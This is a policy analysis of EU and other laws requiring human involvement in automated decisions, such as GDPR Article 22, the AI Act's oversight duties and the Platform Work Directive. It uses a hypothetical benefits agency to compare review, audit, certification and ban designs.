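In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, following a 2020 complaint by a French human rights group on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French data protection authority, the Dutch authority fined Uber because its software had blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, in some cases permanently, without any person taking part in the decisions. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that only one fine under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has been larger, and that Uber will appeal.

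Uber was in breach whether or not the software was right about a particular driver. Even if Uber had added a second program that caught half of the first one's mistakes, the drivers would still have faced decisions made without a person. Some less strict rules require a person only when somebody complains, and others require only that a person be able to step in.

### The limit on solely automated decisions

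Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a benefit has legal effects. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, explains that the article works as a general prohibition, although it reads like a right that people have to claim. Article 22(2) allows three exceptions:

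- **Contract:** the decision is necessary to enter into or carry out a contract with the person.
- **Law:** EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- **Consent:** the person has explicitly agreed.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision (Article 22(3)). That paragraph does not mention decisions authorised by law, but in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), that the safeguards in such a law must include human intervention too. The Court also required sound statistical methods and technical measures that reduce errors and prevent discrimination. A self-check could be one of those measures, but the Court required them in addition to human intervention.

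A self-check therefore cannot remove a decision from the scope of Article 22(1). If one model refuses a claim and two others confirm the refusal, the decision is still solely automated. Deferring some cases to a caseworker changes this only for those claimants.

Article 22(3) gives the claimant a right to "human intervention", which a self-check cannot provide either, however accurate it is. Levitina notes that the paragraph does not specify whether a person or a machine must hear the claimant's point of view, but argues that the final arbiter of an automated decision could not logically be another layer of automation. The wording is a better argument than logic, because a second program with access to payroll data might well correct the first program's mistake. The agency could still let software correct obvious errors first, as long as the claimant can reach a person if she is not satisfied.

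The benefits agency would normally rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law, so the GDPR does not necessarily stop it from sending refusals that no caseworker has read. One such law, Section 31a of Book X of Germany's Social Code, lets authorities decide on social benefits fully automatically unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. The authority must also consider important facts stated by the claimant that the automated procedure would not pick up. A confidence threshold could help choose which cases go to officials, but it would probably miss the stranger's income record unless the claimant had mentioned her real employer and the agency had a way to notice.

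### When a person's involvement counts

In the SCHUFA case, a bank refused someone a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed the applicant an explanation, and the bank could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

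Under the ruling, a self-check's score looks more like the decision itself as it becomes more accurate, because staff have more reason to follow it in nearly every case. SCHUFA had passed its score to another company, and courts may treat scores used within one agency differently. But if caseworkers refused almost every claim that a second model rated as ineligible, a claimant could argue that the model's rating was the decision.

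*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* recounts a legal challenge by four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown the employees' involvement to be much more than symbolic.

According to Levitina's summary of guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider more than one source of information. A caseworker who sees only the system's recommendation would fail this test, but one who phones the employer about a doubtful income record would be much more likely to pass.

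The GDPR does not, however, set a minimum for how many errors a reviewer must catch, and Levitina criticises its lack of requirements for the quality of human decisions. A conscientious caseworker who corrects only a fifth of wrong refusals, as the inexperienced radiologists did with wrong suggestions, might satisfy Article 22, while a payroll check that catches 90 percent of wrong refusals would not. This difference is defensible if the purpose is to give claimants someone who can hear them and answer for the decision. If the purpose is to prevent wrongful refusals, the law may favour the less effective safeguard.

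Token involvement is also hard to detect. An organisation that adds a reviewer may conclude that its decisions are no longer solely automated and that it need not tell people about the automation. Levitina warns that without this information, people can hardly discover a breach or exercise their rights. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Uber says people now take part in its deactivation decisions and drivers can challenge them. An outsider would need records of individual reviews to judge whether that involvement is meaningful.

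### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The amended article would list the conditions that allow solely automated decisions, instead of opening with a right not to be subject to them. The Commission also wanted to make the contract exception easier to use.

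EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, because it appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The explanatory text in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a later draft dated 22 June, again describes Article 22 as a right but keeps the change to the contract exception. An organisation could use a solely automated decision for a contract even if a person could have made the decision instead. If several automated methods worked equally well, it would have to choose the least intrusive.

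A lender relying on this exception must currently explain why an automated decision is necessary, and the fact that its staff could assess the application counts against it. Under the June draft, that fact would no longer prevent the lender from automating the decision. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of EDRi objects that automation could become lawful simply because a company's business model depends on it (Vorniceanu, 2026, *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*). Applicants would keep their right to human intervention after the decision, so the change would mostly affect people who do not use that right. It would make little difference to the benefits agency, which relies on a law rather than a contract.

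Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members agree their own position. Parliament was still discussing the proposal in mid-November, so the existing Article 22 continues to apply.

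The package could also make Article 22 harder to enforce. In Amsterdam, drivers used their right of access under the GDPR to obtain data about Uber's systems. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute, which concludes that the package would give employers more grounds to refuse such requests, for example because a worker wants evidence for an employment dispute. A driver who cannot find out how Uber made a decision will have trouble proving that no person was involved.

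### What overseers must be able to do under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates the design and use of high-risk systems, including many of those that decide on jobs or public benefits. The Commission has estimated that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, according to Laux and Ruschemeier. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign the task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14(4) lists what the overseers must be able to do. A self-check could help with every item:

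| What overseers must be able to do | How a self-check could help in the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor how it works | Warn a supervisor when refusal rates change suddenly |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Show her how often she has accepted refusals that a later check found to be wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Point her to the record and the legal rule behind a refusal |
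| Decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output | Hold back a doubtful refusal until she has decided |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Suspend the system while she is away |

Article 14 still requires a person to have these abilities. A provider would not comply if a fairness monitor could suspend the system but the supervisor could not.

Article 14(2) also prevents a provider from arguing that its self-checks have made overseers unnecessary. Under this provision, human oversight should prevent or minimise risks, in particular those that "persist despite the application of other requirements" in the same part of the Act. Those requirements include risk management, good data, accuracy and robustness. A filter or a verifier can help a provider meet them, and Article 15 mentions technical redundancy, such as backup systems, as a way to achieve robustness. Human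 oversight is still required to deal with the risks that remain.

Better self-checks could still reduce how much oversight the Act requires. Article 14(3) requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, so an agency whose payroll check reliably finds mismatched incomes could justify having fewer supervisors. Article 14 also does not generally require a person to approve each decision. A supervisor who watches the system and can reverse its refusals may be enough. In Baum and Laux's terms, she would be a switch rather than a gate.

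The Act requires less to address the overseers' own weaknesses. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the only psychological bias the Act names is automation bias. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals favoured German applicants even without AI. A warning about relying too much on a machine would not address that preference, but a monitor that compared the overseers' decisions by nationality could reveal it.

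These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The amending regulation, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The reason given in the compromise text, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, was that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. Until December 2027, the benefits agency's duty to involve a person will therefore come mainly from the GDPR and national law.

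### Two people for a biometric match

The AI Act has one rule that requires people to confirm individual results. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, in which a system searches for a person in a database. Suppose a stadium operator, where national law allows it, uses cameras to compare visitors' faces with photographs of people it has banned. The operator may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as face unlock on a phone.

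A second face recognition program cannot replace either of the two human reviewers, even if it makes fewer mistakes. But it could reject doubtful matches before the reviewers see them, because the Act requires human confirmation only before the operator acts on a match.

Two reviewers, like two self-checks, add little protection if the same blurred photograph misleads both. The requirement that they check "separately" should at least stop one from copying the other. But recital 73 of the Act allows one reviewer to be the person who operates the system, and accepts an automatic log entry as a sufficient record of their checks. The log can record that two people clicked "confirm", but not how carefully they compared the faces.

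The requirement for two people does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The general duty of human oversight still applies, but someone the police wrongly identify may have less protection than a visitor to a stadium, even though a wrong arrest is usually worse than being turned away at a gate. The argument for the exception is that the police may have only minutes to act. A legislator who accepts this argument could still require a second review soon after the arrest.

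### Sensitive data for bias checks

The 2026 amendments also widened what self-checks may do. A monitor can compare refusal rates between ethnic groups only if it has data on ethnicity. The GDPR treats ethnicity, like health, religion and sexual orientation, as a special category of personal data, which organisations may process only under strict conditions.

The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a keeps this permission and extends it to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The benefits agency could therefore run such a check itself instead of depending on the company that sold it the software. It would have to meet several conditions, which Future of Life Institute reproduces in full:

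- The check must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must not be enough.
- The agency must limit the data's reuse, secure it, for example with pseudonyms, and control who has access.
- Other parties must not receive or access the data.
- The agency must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
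- Its records must explain why it needed the data.

These conditions suit an occasional test better than a monitor that runs all year. An agency that wants to watch continuously for new bias would have to explain why it still needs the data after correcting the bias it found. The ban on access by other parties may also make it harder for outside auditors to repeat the test. This is a disadvantage, since the agency could misinterpret its own results, but a database of claimants' ethnicity or religion would be dangerous if it leaked or if officials used it for another purpose.

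The EU's data protection authorities supported a legal basis for bias checks but had reservations about extending it beyond high-risk systems, according to Arnold & Porter's *EU Digital Omnibus*. The adopted text covers other systems only where bias is likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. It does not require anyone to check these systems for bias, nor does it require deployers of high-risk systems to check theirs. Article 4a allows a better self-check, but it neither requires the agency to run one nor changes the duty to have human overseers.

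### Filters and complaints on online platforms

EU law lets online platforms automate far more of their first decisions. When a user complains that a platform has removed her video or suspended her account, Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. Verfassungsblog points out that this requirement implies that platforms may automate everything before the complaint stage.

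A self-check could compare the video with the platform's rules, find similar cases and propose an answer to the complaint, but it could not give the final answer without supervision. The law's wording does not clearly require an employee to watch every disputed video, so a platform might argue that the employee can supervise a largely automated process instead. That would weaken the rule considerably, because a similar process may already have removed the user's video.

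The rule also helps only people who complain, and few YouTube users appealed when the platform relied more on software in spring 2020. A platform needs another way to find mistakes among the removals that nobody appeals.

In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19), the Court of Justice considered how accurate the first, automated decision has to be. The EU's 2019 copyright directive makes platforms liable for infringing uploads unless, among other things, they make best efforts to keep out works that rightholders have identified. Large platforms can hardly do this without automatic filters. Poland argued that the filters would violate freedom of expression and asked the Court to annul the provisions.

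The Court dismissed the case in April 2022 but interpreted the directive strictly. In paragraph 67, which Verfassungsblog quotes, it held that the need for safeguards is "all the greater" where an automated process interferes with fundamental rights. A filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads, and therefore blocks lawful ones, would be incompatible with freedom of expression. Platforms also do not have to block content if finding it unlawful would require an independent assessment. A filter can recognise a complete copy of a film but may be unable to tell whether a two-minute extract is a parody, which copyright law permits.

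The directive also requires a person to review decisions to remove or block uploads when users complain (Article 17(9)). Even an accurate filter would breach this requirement without human review. Human review would not make up for a filter that blocks many lawful uploads, because a political video restored after a week may have lost most of its audience. The Court's approach therefore gives self-checks an important role in protecting rights while still requiring a person to review disputes.

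### Decisions about workers

The Platform Work Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2831) goes further for people who work through platforms such as Uber. Under Article 10(5), a human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that causes equivalent harm. There is no exception for contracts or consent. Software may flag suspected fraud and a self-check may test the evidence, but a person must decide whether to block a driver's account.

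The directive also tries to make human oversight effective. Platforms must employ enough overseers with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. The directive protects these overseers against dismissal or other disadvantages for doing their job. This addresses the caseworker's fear of blame, which appears in the EDPS's list of flawed assumptions. Under Article 11, workers can obtain an explanation of decisions that an automated system made or supported. If they ask for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

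Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Ponce Del Castillo (2026) warns in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* that the proposed changes to the GDPR could weaken these rights without repealing them, because workers also use the GDPR to obtain evidence. A driver could still have a right to a human decision but find it harder to prove that she had not received one.

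The United Kingdom, by contrast, now generally allows solely automated decisions, even significant ones, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British version of Article 22. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use special categories of data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so a token reviewer does not exempt an organisation from these safeguards.

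A British lender can let software decide and rely on self-checks to find mistakes, as long as a person is available afterwards. EU law differs less for a benefits agency, because an EU country can pass a law allowing the same arrangement. Its weakness is that claimants have to ask for the person, and few of the people Michigan accused of fraud appealed.

In September 2026, California banned employers from firing workers on the decision of AI alone. The ban requires a person to be involved before a worker loses her income, without her having to complain first. It will protect her only if the manager examines her case. If managers approve whatever the software recommends, California's courts may have to decide, as the Amsterdam court did, how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as made by software alone.

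## What regulators could require

California's new rule, like most laws that require human oversight, doesn't specify how well the person must do the job. Regulators could demand more human review, better self-checks or evidence that the safeguards work, or they could forbid some uses of AI.

The benefits agency example allows a rough comparison of five such designs. Suppose 20,000 of the agency's 100,000 yearly decisions are refusals, including the 2,000 wrongful ones. As before, its self-check flags 1,100 of the wrongful refusals and 5 percent of the correct decisions. This leaves 18,000 refusals unflagged, 900 of them wrongful. A proper investigation, which may include a call to the employer, takes an hour, and a full-time caseworker has about 1,600 hours a year.

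| Requirement | What it assumes | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every refusal | Reviewers have the time, information and authority to find errors | 12 or 13 caseworkers | Staff approve files without reading them |
| People review flagged and contested cases and a random sample | Auditors can find out the right answers for the sample | About 5 caseworkers | Errors outside the sample stand until the agency finds their cause |
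| An outside body certifies the self-check and publishes its miss rates by group | The certifier has enough cases with known answers from each group | About 1,000 investigations per group, repeated regularly | The rates go out of date, or developers tune the check to the test |
| The agency proves that human oversight works before it uses the system | Tests predict everyday work | Studies and a later start | The agency tests its best reviewers under ideal conditions |
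| The law bans the use | Legislators can define what they are banning | The benefits of automation | Organisations describe the system as something else |

### A person for every case

If the agency paid for one caseworker instead of 12 or 13, she would have less than five minutes for each refusal, about as long as Nevada planned for its unemployment rulings. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each decision the strongest form of human control, but warns that it becomes rubber-stamping when there are many decisions to approve. According to *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, meaningful oversight takes the same time, attention and expertise that the technology was supposed to free up. This problem is worst with general-purpose AI, which takes over the analysis, so a reviewer may have to redo it to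 check it.

Even well-funded review can increase the number of errors. If caseworkers reverse 60 percent of the wrongful refusals and 10 percent of the correct ones, the rates assumed earlier for flagged cases, they help 1,200 claimants and leave 800 wrongly refused. They also grant 1,800 claims from people who don't qualify, so total errors rise from 2,000 to 2,600. A parliament might accept this because someone wrongly refused can lose her home, whereas a wrongful grant costs the agency money.

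A rule that measures oversight by counting signatures may also favour the weaker safeguard. Baum and Laux point out that a supervisor who really monitors a running system can protect people better than a caseworker who approves each file with little scrutiny.

### Flags, complaints and a random sample

The agency could instead have people investigate the 6,000 flagged decisions, the refusals that claimants contest, and a random sample of the refusals the check did not flag. In Michigan, 7 percent of fraud cases went to appeal. If the same share of refused claimants objected and the sample contained 1,000 refusals, staff would investigate at most 8,400 cases.

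Without the sample, nobody would look at a wrongful refusal that the check misses and the claimant accepts. In a random sample of 1,000 unflagged refusals, investigators should find about 50 wrong ones. If they do, the agency can be 95 percent confident that between 3.7 and 6.5 percent of all unflagged refusals are wrong, or between about 670 and 1,180 people. It can then estimate the check's miss rate:

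miss rate = missed / (missed + flagged) = 900 / (900 + 1,100) = 45 percent

Because the figure is estimated from a sample, the true value could be anywhere from 38 to 52 percent. With only the flags, the agency would know that the check had found 1,100 wrongful refusals, but not whether these were nearly all of them or a small fraction.

The sample directly helps only about 50 claimants, but it can also show why the check fails. If 20 of the 50 refusals were based on someone else's income, about 360 of the 900 probably were too, and the agency can search for the others or add a payroll check.

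The audit has to be repeated because, as Li and colleagues note, the right answers can change while the inputs look the same. For example, if employers started including travel expenses in the wages they report, the income records would look normal but would no longer show what people earn.

The agency has to give investigators outside information and sample extra cases from small groups. If people with no fixed address make up 2 percent of the unflagged refusals, a random sample of 1,000 will include only about 20 of them. If 4 of those 20 refusals were wrong, the true error rate for the group could be anywhere between 6 and 44 percent.

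Regulators should also check whether people can use the complaints procedure. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against judging the procedure by the number of complaints, since people may not know about it or may fear the consequences of complaining. It recommends examining how accessible the procedure is, how long it takes, how often it leads to a correction, whether the same problems recur, and whether a different person re-examines the case.

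This design can include human approval of each decision where mistakes do the most harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends this for decisions above a certain value and for decisions about vulnerable people. For example, the agency could require a caseworker's approval before it refuses anyone with no fixed address.

### Certified self-checks

A regulator could also let the agency decide how many reviewers it needs, but require an outside body to certify the self-check and publish the check's miss rate for each group. A claimants' association could then see, for instance, that the check misses 30 percent of wrongful refusals among people with one employer and 70 percent among people with several.

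The certifier needs roughly 100 wrongful refusals from a group to estimate that group's miss rate to within about 10 percentage points. If one refusal in ten is wrong, it has to investigate about 1,000 refusals per group to find that many. For small minorities, agencies that use the same check could pool their cases, but only if their claimants and records are similar.

Many companies also build their systems on other companies' models. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a checklist, developed with a bank, for recruitment systems that use another company's language model to read CVs and score applicants. Under the AI Act, the company that builds the recruitment system must show that the system complies, but it may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. Published miss rates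 avoid part of this problem, since a certifier can measure them without knowing how the model works. But they apply only to the version tested, and an update could make the certificate worthless. The certifier would also have to keep its test cases secret and replace them regularly.

### Green's case against oversight mandates

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills. He argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them, so the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. Agencies can praise an algorithm for being more accurate than their staff, cite staff oversight when critics worry about its errors, and blame the staff when something goes wrong.

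In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this reasoning contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. Green argues that if the court doubted the accuracy or fairness of COMPAS, it should have examined those problems instead of relying on judges to correct them.

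In another example, Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed the detectives and said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detectives had investigated badly, but the police leadership had chosen the system.

Better reviewers would not fully answer this criticism. If a system is unjust even when it is accurate, as critics say of police facial recognition, an excellent reviewer makes it harder to argue for banning the system.

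Green's examples show that officials use human oversight to defend their systems, but not that they would have given up the systems without it. Michigan ran MiDAS for almost two years with no human backup, so agencies may adopt flawed software even when they cannot cite human oversight to defend it.

### Proof before use

Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before they adopt it:

1. The agency checks whether the use crosses a red line, meaning that it would violate fundamental rights however well the algorithm worked.
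2. It assesses how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, based on rigorous and transparent tests.
3. If it wants people to work with the algorithm or oversee it, researchers test the combination, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with practitioners.
4. The agency publishes its evidence and a plan for monitoring the human oversight in use. The public or a democratically accountable body then approves or rejects the proposal.

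Green accepts mostly or fully automated decisions where they need little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, and warns that too much human involvement could make them worse. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. The same applies in mixed cases, unless studies show that the algorithm helps people decide. The benefits agency might therefore automate income calculations but leave exceptions to caseworkers.

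Cambridge, Massachusetts already uses a similar approval process for surveillance technology. City departments must publish reports on a technology's uses and impact, and the City Council discusses the reports at a public meeting before deciding whether to approve the technology.

Green's proposal sets a higher standard for new algorithms than for existing procedures. Amsterdam stopped its welfare algorithm when the pilot showed bias, and went back to caseworkers who had also shown bias in the city's own test. Green notes that an agency can reject an algorithm and still reform its old procedure, but his proposal does not require that reform. A regulator could close this gap by testing the caseworkers on the same files as the algorithm.

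Requiring proof is also different from abolishing the present mandates, a step Green rejects. He reports that some regulators have dropped their calls for limits on solely automated decisions because adding a token reviewer is an easy way around them. If a government dropped these limits without replacing them, claimants could lose the only person who might look at their case.

EU law offers few alternatives. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026), in *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them*, call redress a core weakness of the AI Act. Anyone can complain to an authority, but the Act does not require it to respond or investigate. The Commission withdrew a planned directive on AI liability that would have helped people get evidence before going to court. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, people can ask a court to order disclosure only after they have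 sued. The GDPR gives people stronger rights, including the right to sue organisations and regulators that fail in their duties, but it can be hard to tell which of the companies behind an AI system is responsible.

A reviewer who reverses only a fifth of wrongful refusals would still help 400 of the 2,000 wrongly refused claimants if she saw every refusal. This is a reason to keep the human review mandate until a replacement is in force, but not to treat it as evidence that a system is safe.

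### Testing whether oversight works

To enforce any rule on human oversight, a regulator must be able to tell good oversight from bad. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* compares two ways of doing this under Article 14 of the AI Act. One is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm that the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. A checklist audit costs little, but an overseer could meet every requirement and still miss most errors.

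The alternative to a checklist is to observe overseers at work and measure how often they notice wrong outputs and correctly override them. This requires experts in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear when to repeat the tests, for example after a software update or a change of staff. The paper suggests starting with a checklist and adding empirical tests where its results are unclear.

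To count errors, the researchers need to know the right answers. Planted files can provide these for a mistake like the stranger's income, but fairness is much harder to test this way because people disagree about which outcome is fair. According to the paper, without concrete standards, organisations could present almost any arrangement as compliant, and small businesses might avoid AI because they can't tell what the law requires.

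Bauer (2026) similarly argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that regulators can confirm that an organisation has appointed and trained a human overseer, but that this is a poor indication of whether the overseer could override a wrong output. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

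Regulators could look at how often reviewers change the system's decisions and how long they spend on each case. But a high correction rate does not prove that oversight is good, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out, so auditors also need to read individual cases. Green found several official guidelines that treat decisions as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often, but an agency could satisfy such a rule by overriding good decisions at random.

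Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, offer a more detailed way to check compliance. They divide the Act's duties for high-risk systems into 11 requirements and 48 sub-requirements, and link these to 66 verification activities. Some activities test how a system behaves, and others, called controls, confirm that an organisation has suitable procedures, documents or safeguards.

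Five of the framework's seven activities for technical robustness are tests, such as deliberately causing faults or checking whether confidence scores match actual accuracy. All seven of its activities for human agency and oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over at any time. When Buscemi and colleagues applied the framework to a system that detects cyberattacks on vehicles made by Scania, they recorded that engineers checked the system's outputs and could override its decisions. The framework does not include a measure of how often the engineers were right.

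An agency that followed the list by Buscemi and colleagues could have measurements of its software but only paperwork about its overseers. Buscemi and colleagues invite others to extend the list. A regulator could add a test of whether overseers catch errors in planted files, at least for errors with a clear right answer. This would fit the advice of Crootof and colleagues to regulate the person and machine as a whole system instead of just adding a person.

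### Bans

Green's red lines cover uses that would be wrong even if the system were accurate. A regulator could also ban a use when nobody can fully write down what the right at stake requires and nobody can review the results. Requiring only one of these conditions would ban too much. For example, courts have no complete specification of discrimination, but they can review individual decisions.

The authority using the asylum tool described in FRA's interviews could not check the tool's results, because it got no feedback on its reports to the security services. Without that feedback, it could not have measured the accuracy of a self-check or a caseworker either. A regulator could ban the tool until the authority had a way to measure accuracy. During the ban, staff would have to read the hearings themselves, and their error rate would also be unknown.

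Organisations can avoid bans and other strict rules by changing how they describe a system. Wilson and colleagues argue that exempting systems in which a person plays a role encourages organisations to claim a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person does. According to Bauer, the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems say that a person's involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk category if that person cannot overturn the output in practice.

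The AI Act also has a "filter" that lets organisations exclude systems from the high-risk category if those systems only do simple or preparatory tasks, such as file handling. FRA wants authorities to apply this filter narrowly, because inaccurate results from such systems can still affect people's rights. Attaching an income record to a claim, the step that put the stranger's income in the file, looks like file handling.

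### Which parts to automate

Different parts of the same system may need different rules. Li and colleagues divide tasks into five tiers according to how well one can check the output, how long and irreversible the chain of actions is, how much people disagree about the goal, and how important it is that someone answers for the result. One system can contain tasks from several tiers, as the benefits system does:

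| Tier | Task in the benefits agency | Recommended oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanically verifiable | Adding up income and comparing it with the legal limit | Review of the specification and the verifier in advance, then almost no outside input |
| Statistically auditable | Matching income records with claimants | Regular audits of samples and continuous monitoring |
| Long-chain and open-ended | An AI agent that handles an application in 100 steps | Checks at set intervals and before irreversible actions, with automatic safeguards |
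| Goal-generating | Setting the largest acceptable gap in errors between groups | People with authority decide, and AI can analyse and advise |
| Accountability-terminal | Decisions that the law reserves for an official | Final approval by a person with the evidence, time and power to refuse it |

The agency could automate almost all of the first task, but the second would need the random sample. The tiers are less helpful to a legislator choosing which decisions to reserve for an official, because the last tier depends on rules that already exist.

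Li and colleagues acknowledge that the grades behind the tiers are qualitative judgements. An agency that wants to save money might treat matching income records as mechanically verifiable because software can confirm that two names are identical. But the law requires the income to belong to the claimant, and identical names do not prove that. Someone other than the agency should therefore review the grades.

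### Independent supervision

All five designs depend on someone who can challenge the agency's account of its own system. *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems*, Riehle's summary of FRA's study, gives two reasons to distrust self-assessments: organisations may lack the necessary knowledge, and they may do only the minimum. The independent, well-resourced supervision that FRA calls for would address both problems. FRA adds that human oversight is not a blanket solution and needs other safeguards.

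FRA also recommends a broad definition of AI, because even fairly simple systems can discriminate. It calls for clear guidance on assessing risks to all fundamental rights, not only privacy and non-discrimination. It also wants the Commission and member states to fund studies and tests of high-risk systems to find out which safeguards work. This may be the most useful recommendation for choosing between the five designs, since FRA's interviews produced little evidence that existing safeguards work.

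Independence matters particularly for the random sample, because an agency that chose the 1,000 refusals itself could leave out difficult cases or investigate them less thoroughly. A supervisor could draw the sample after the agency had made its decisions, have its own staff obtain payslips or employers' records, and publish the results. Investigating the benefits agency's sample would take about 1,000 hours a year, less than one full-time post.
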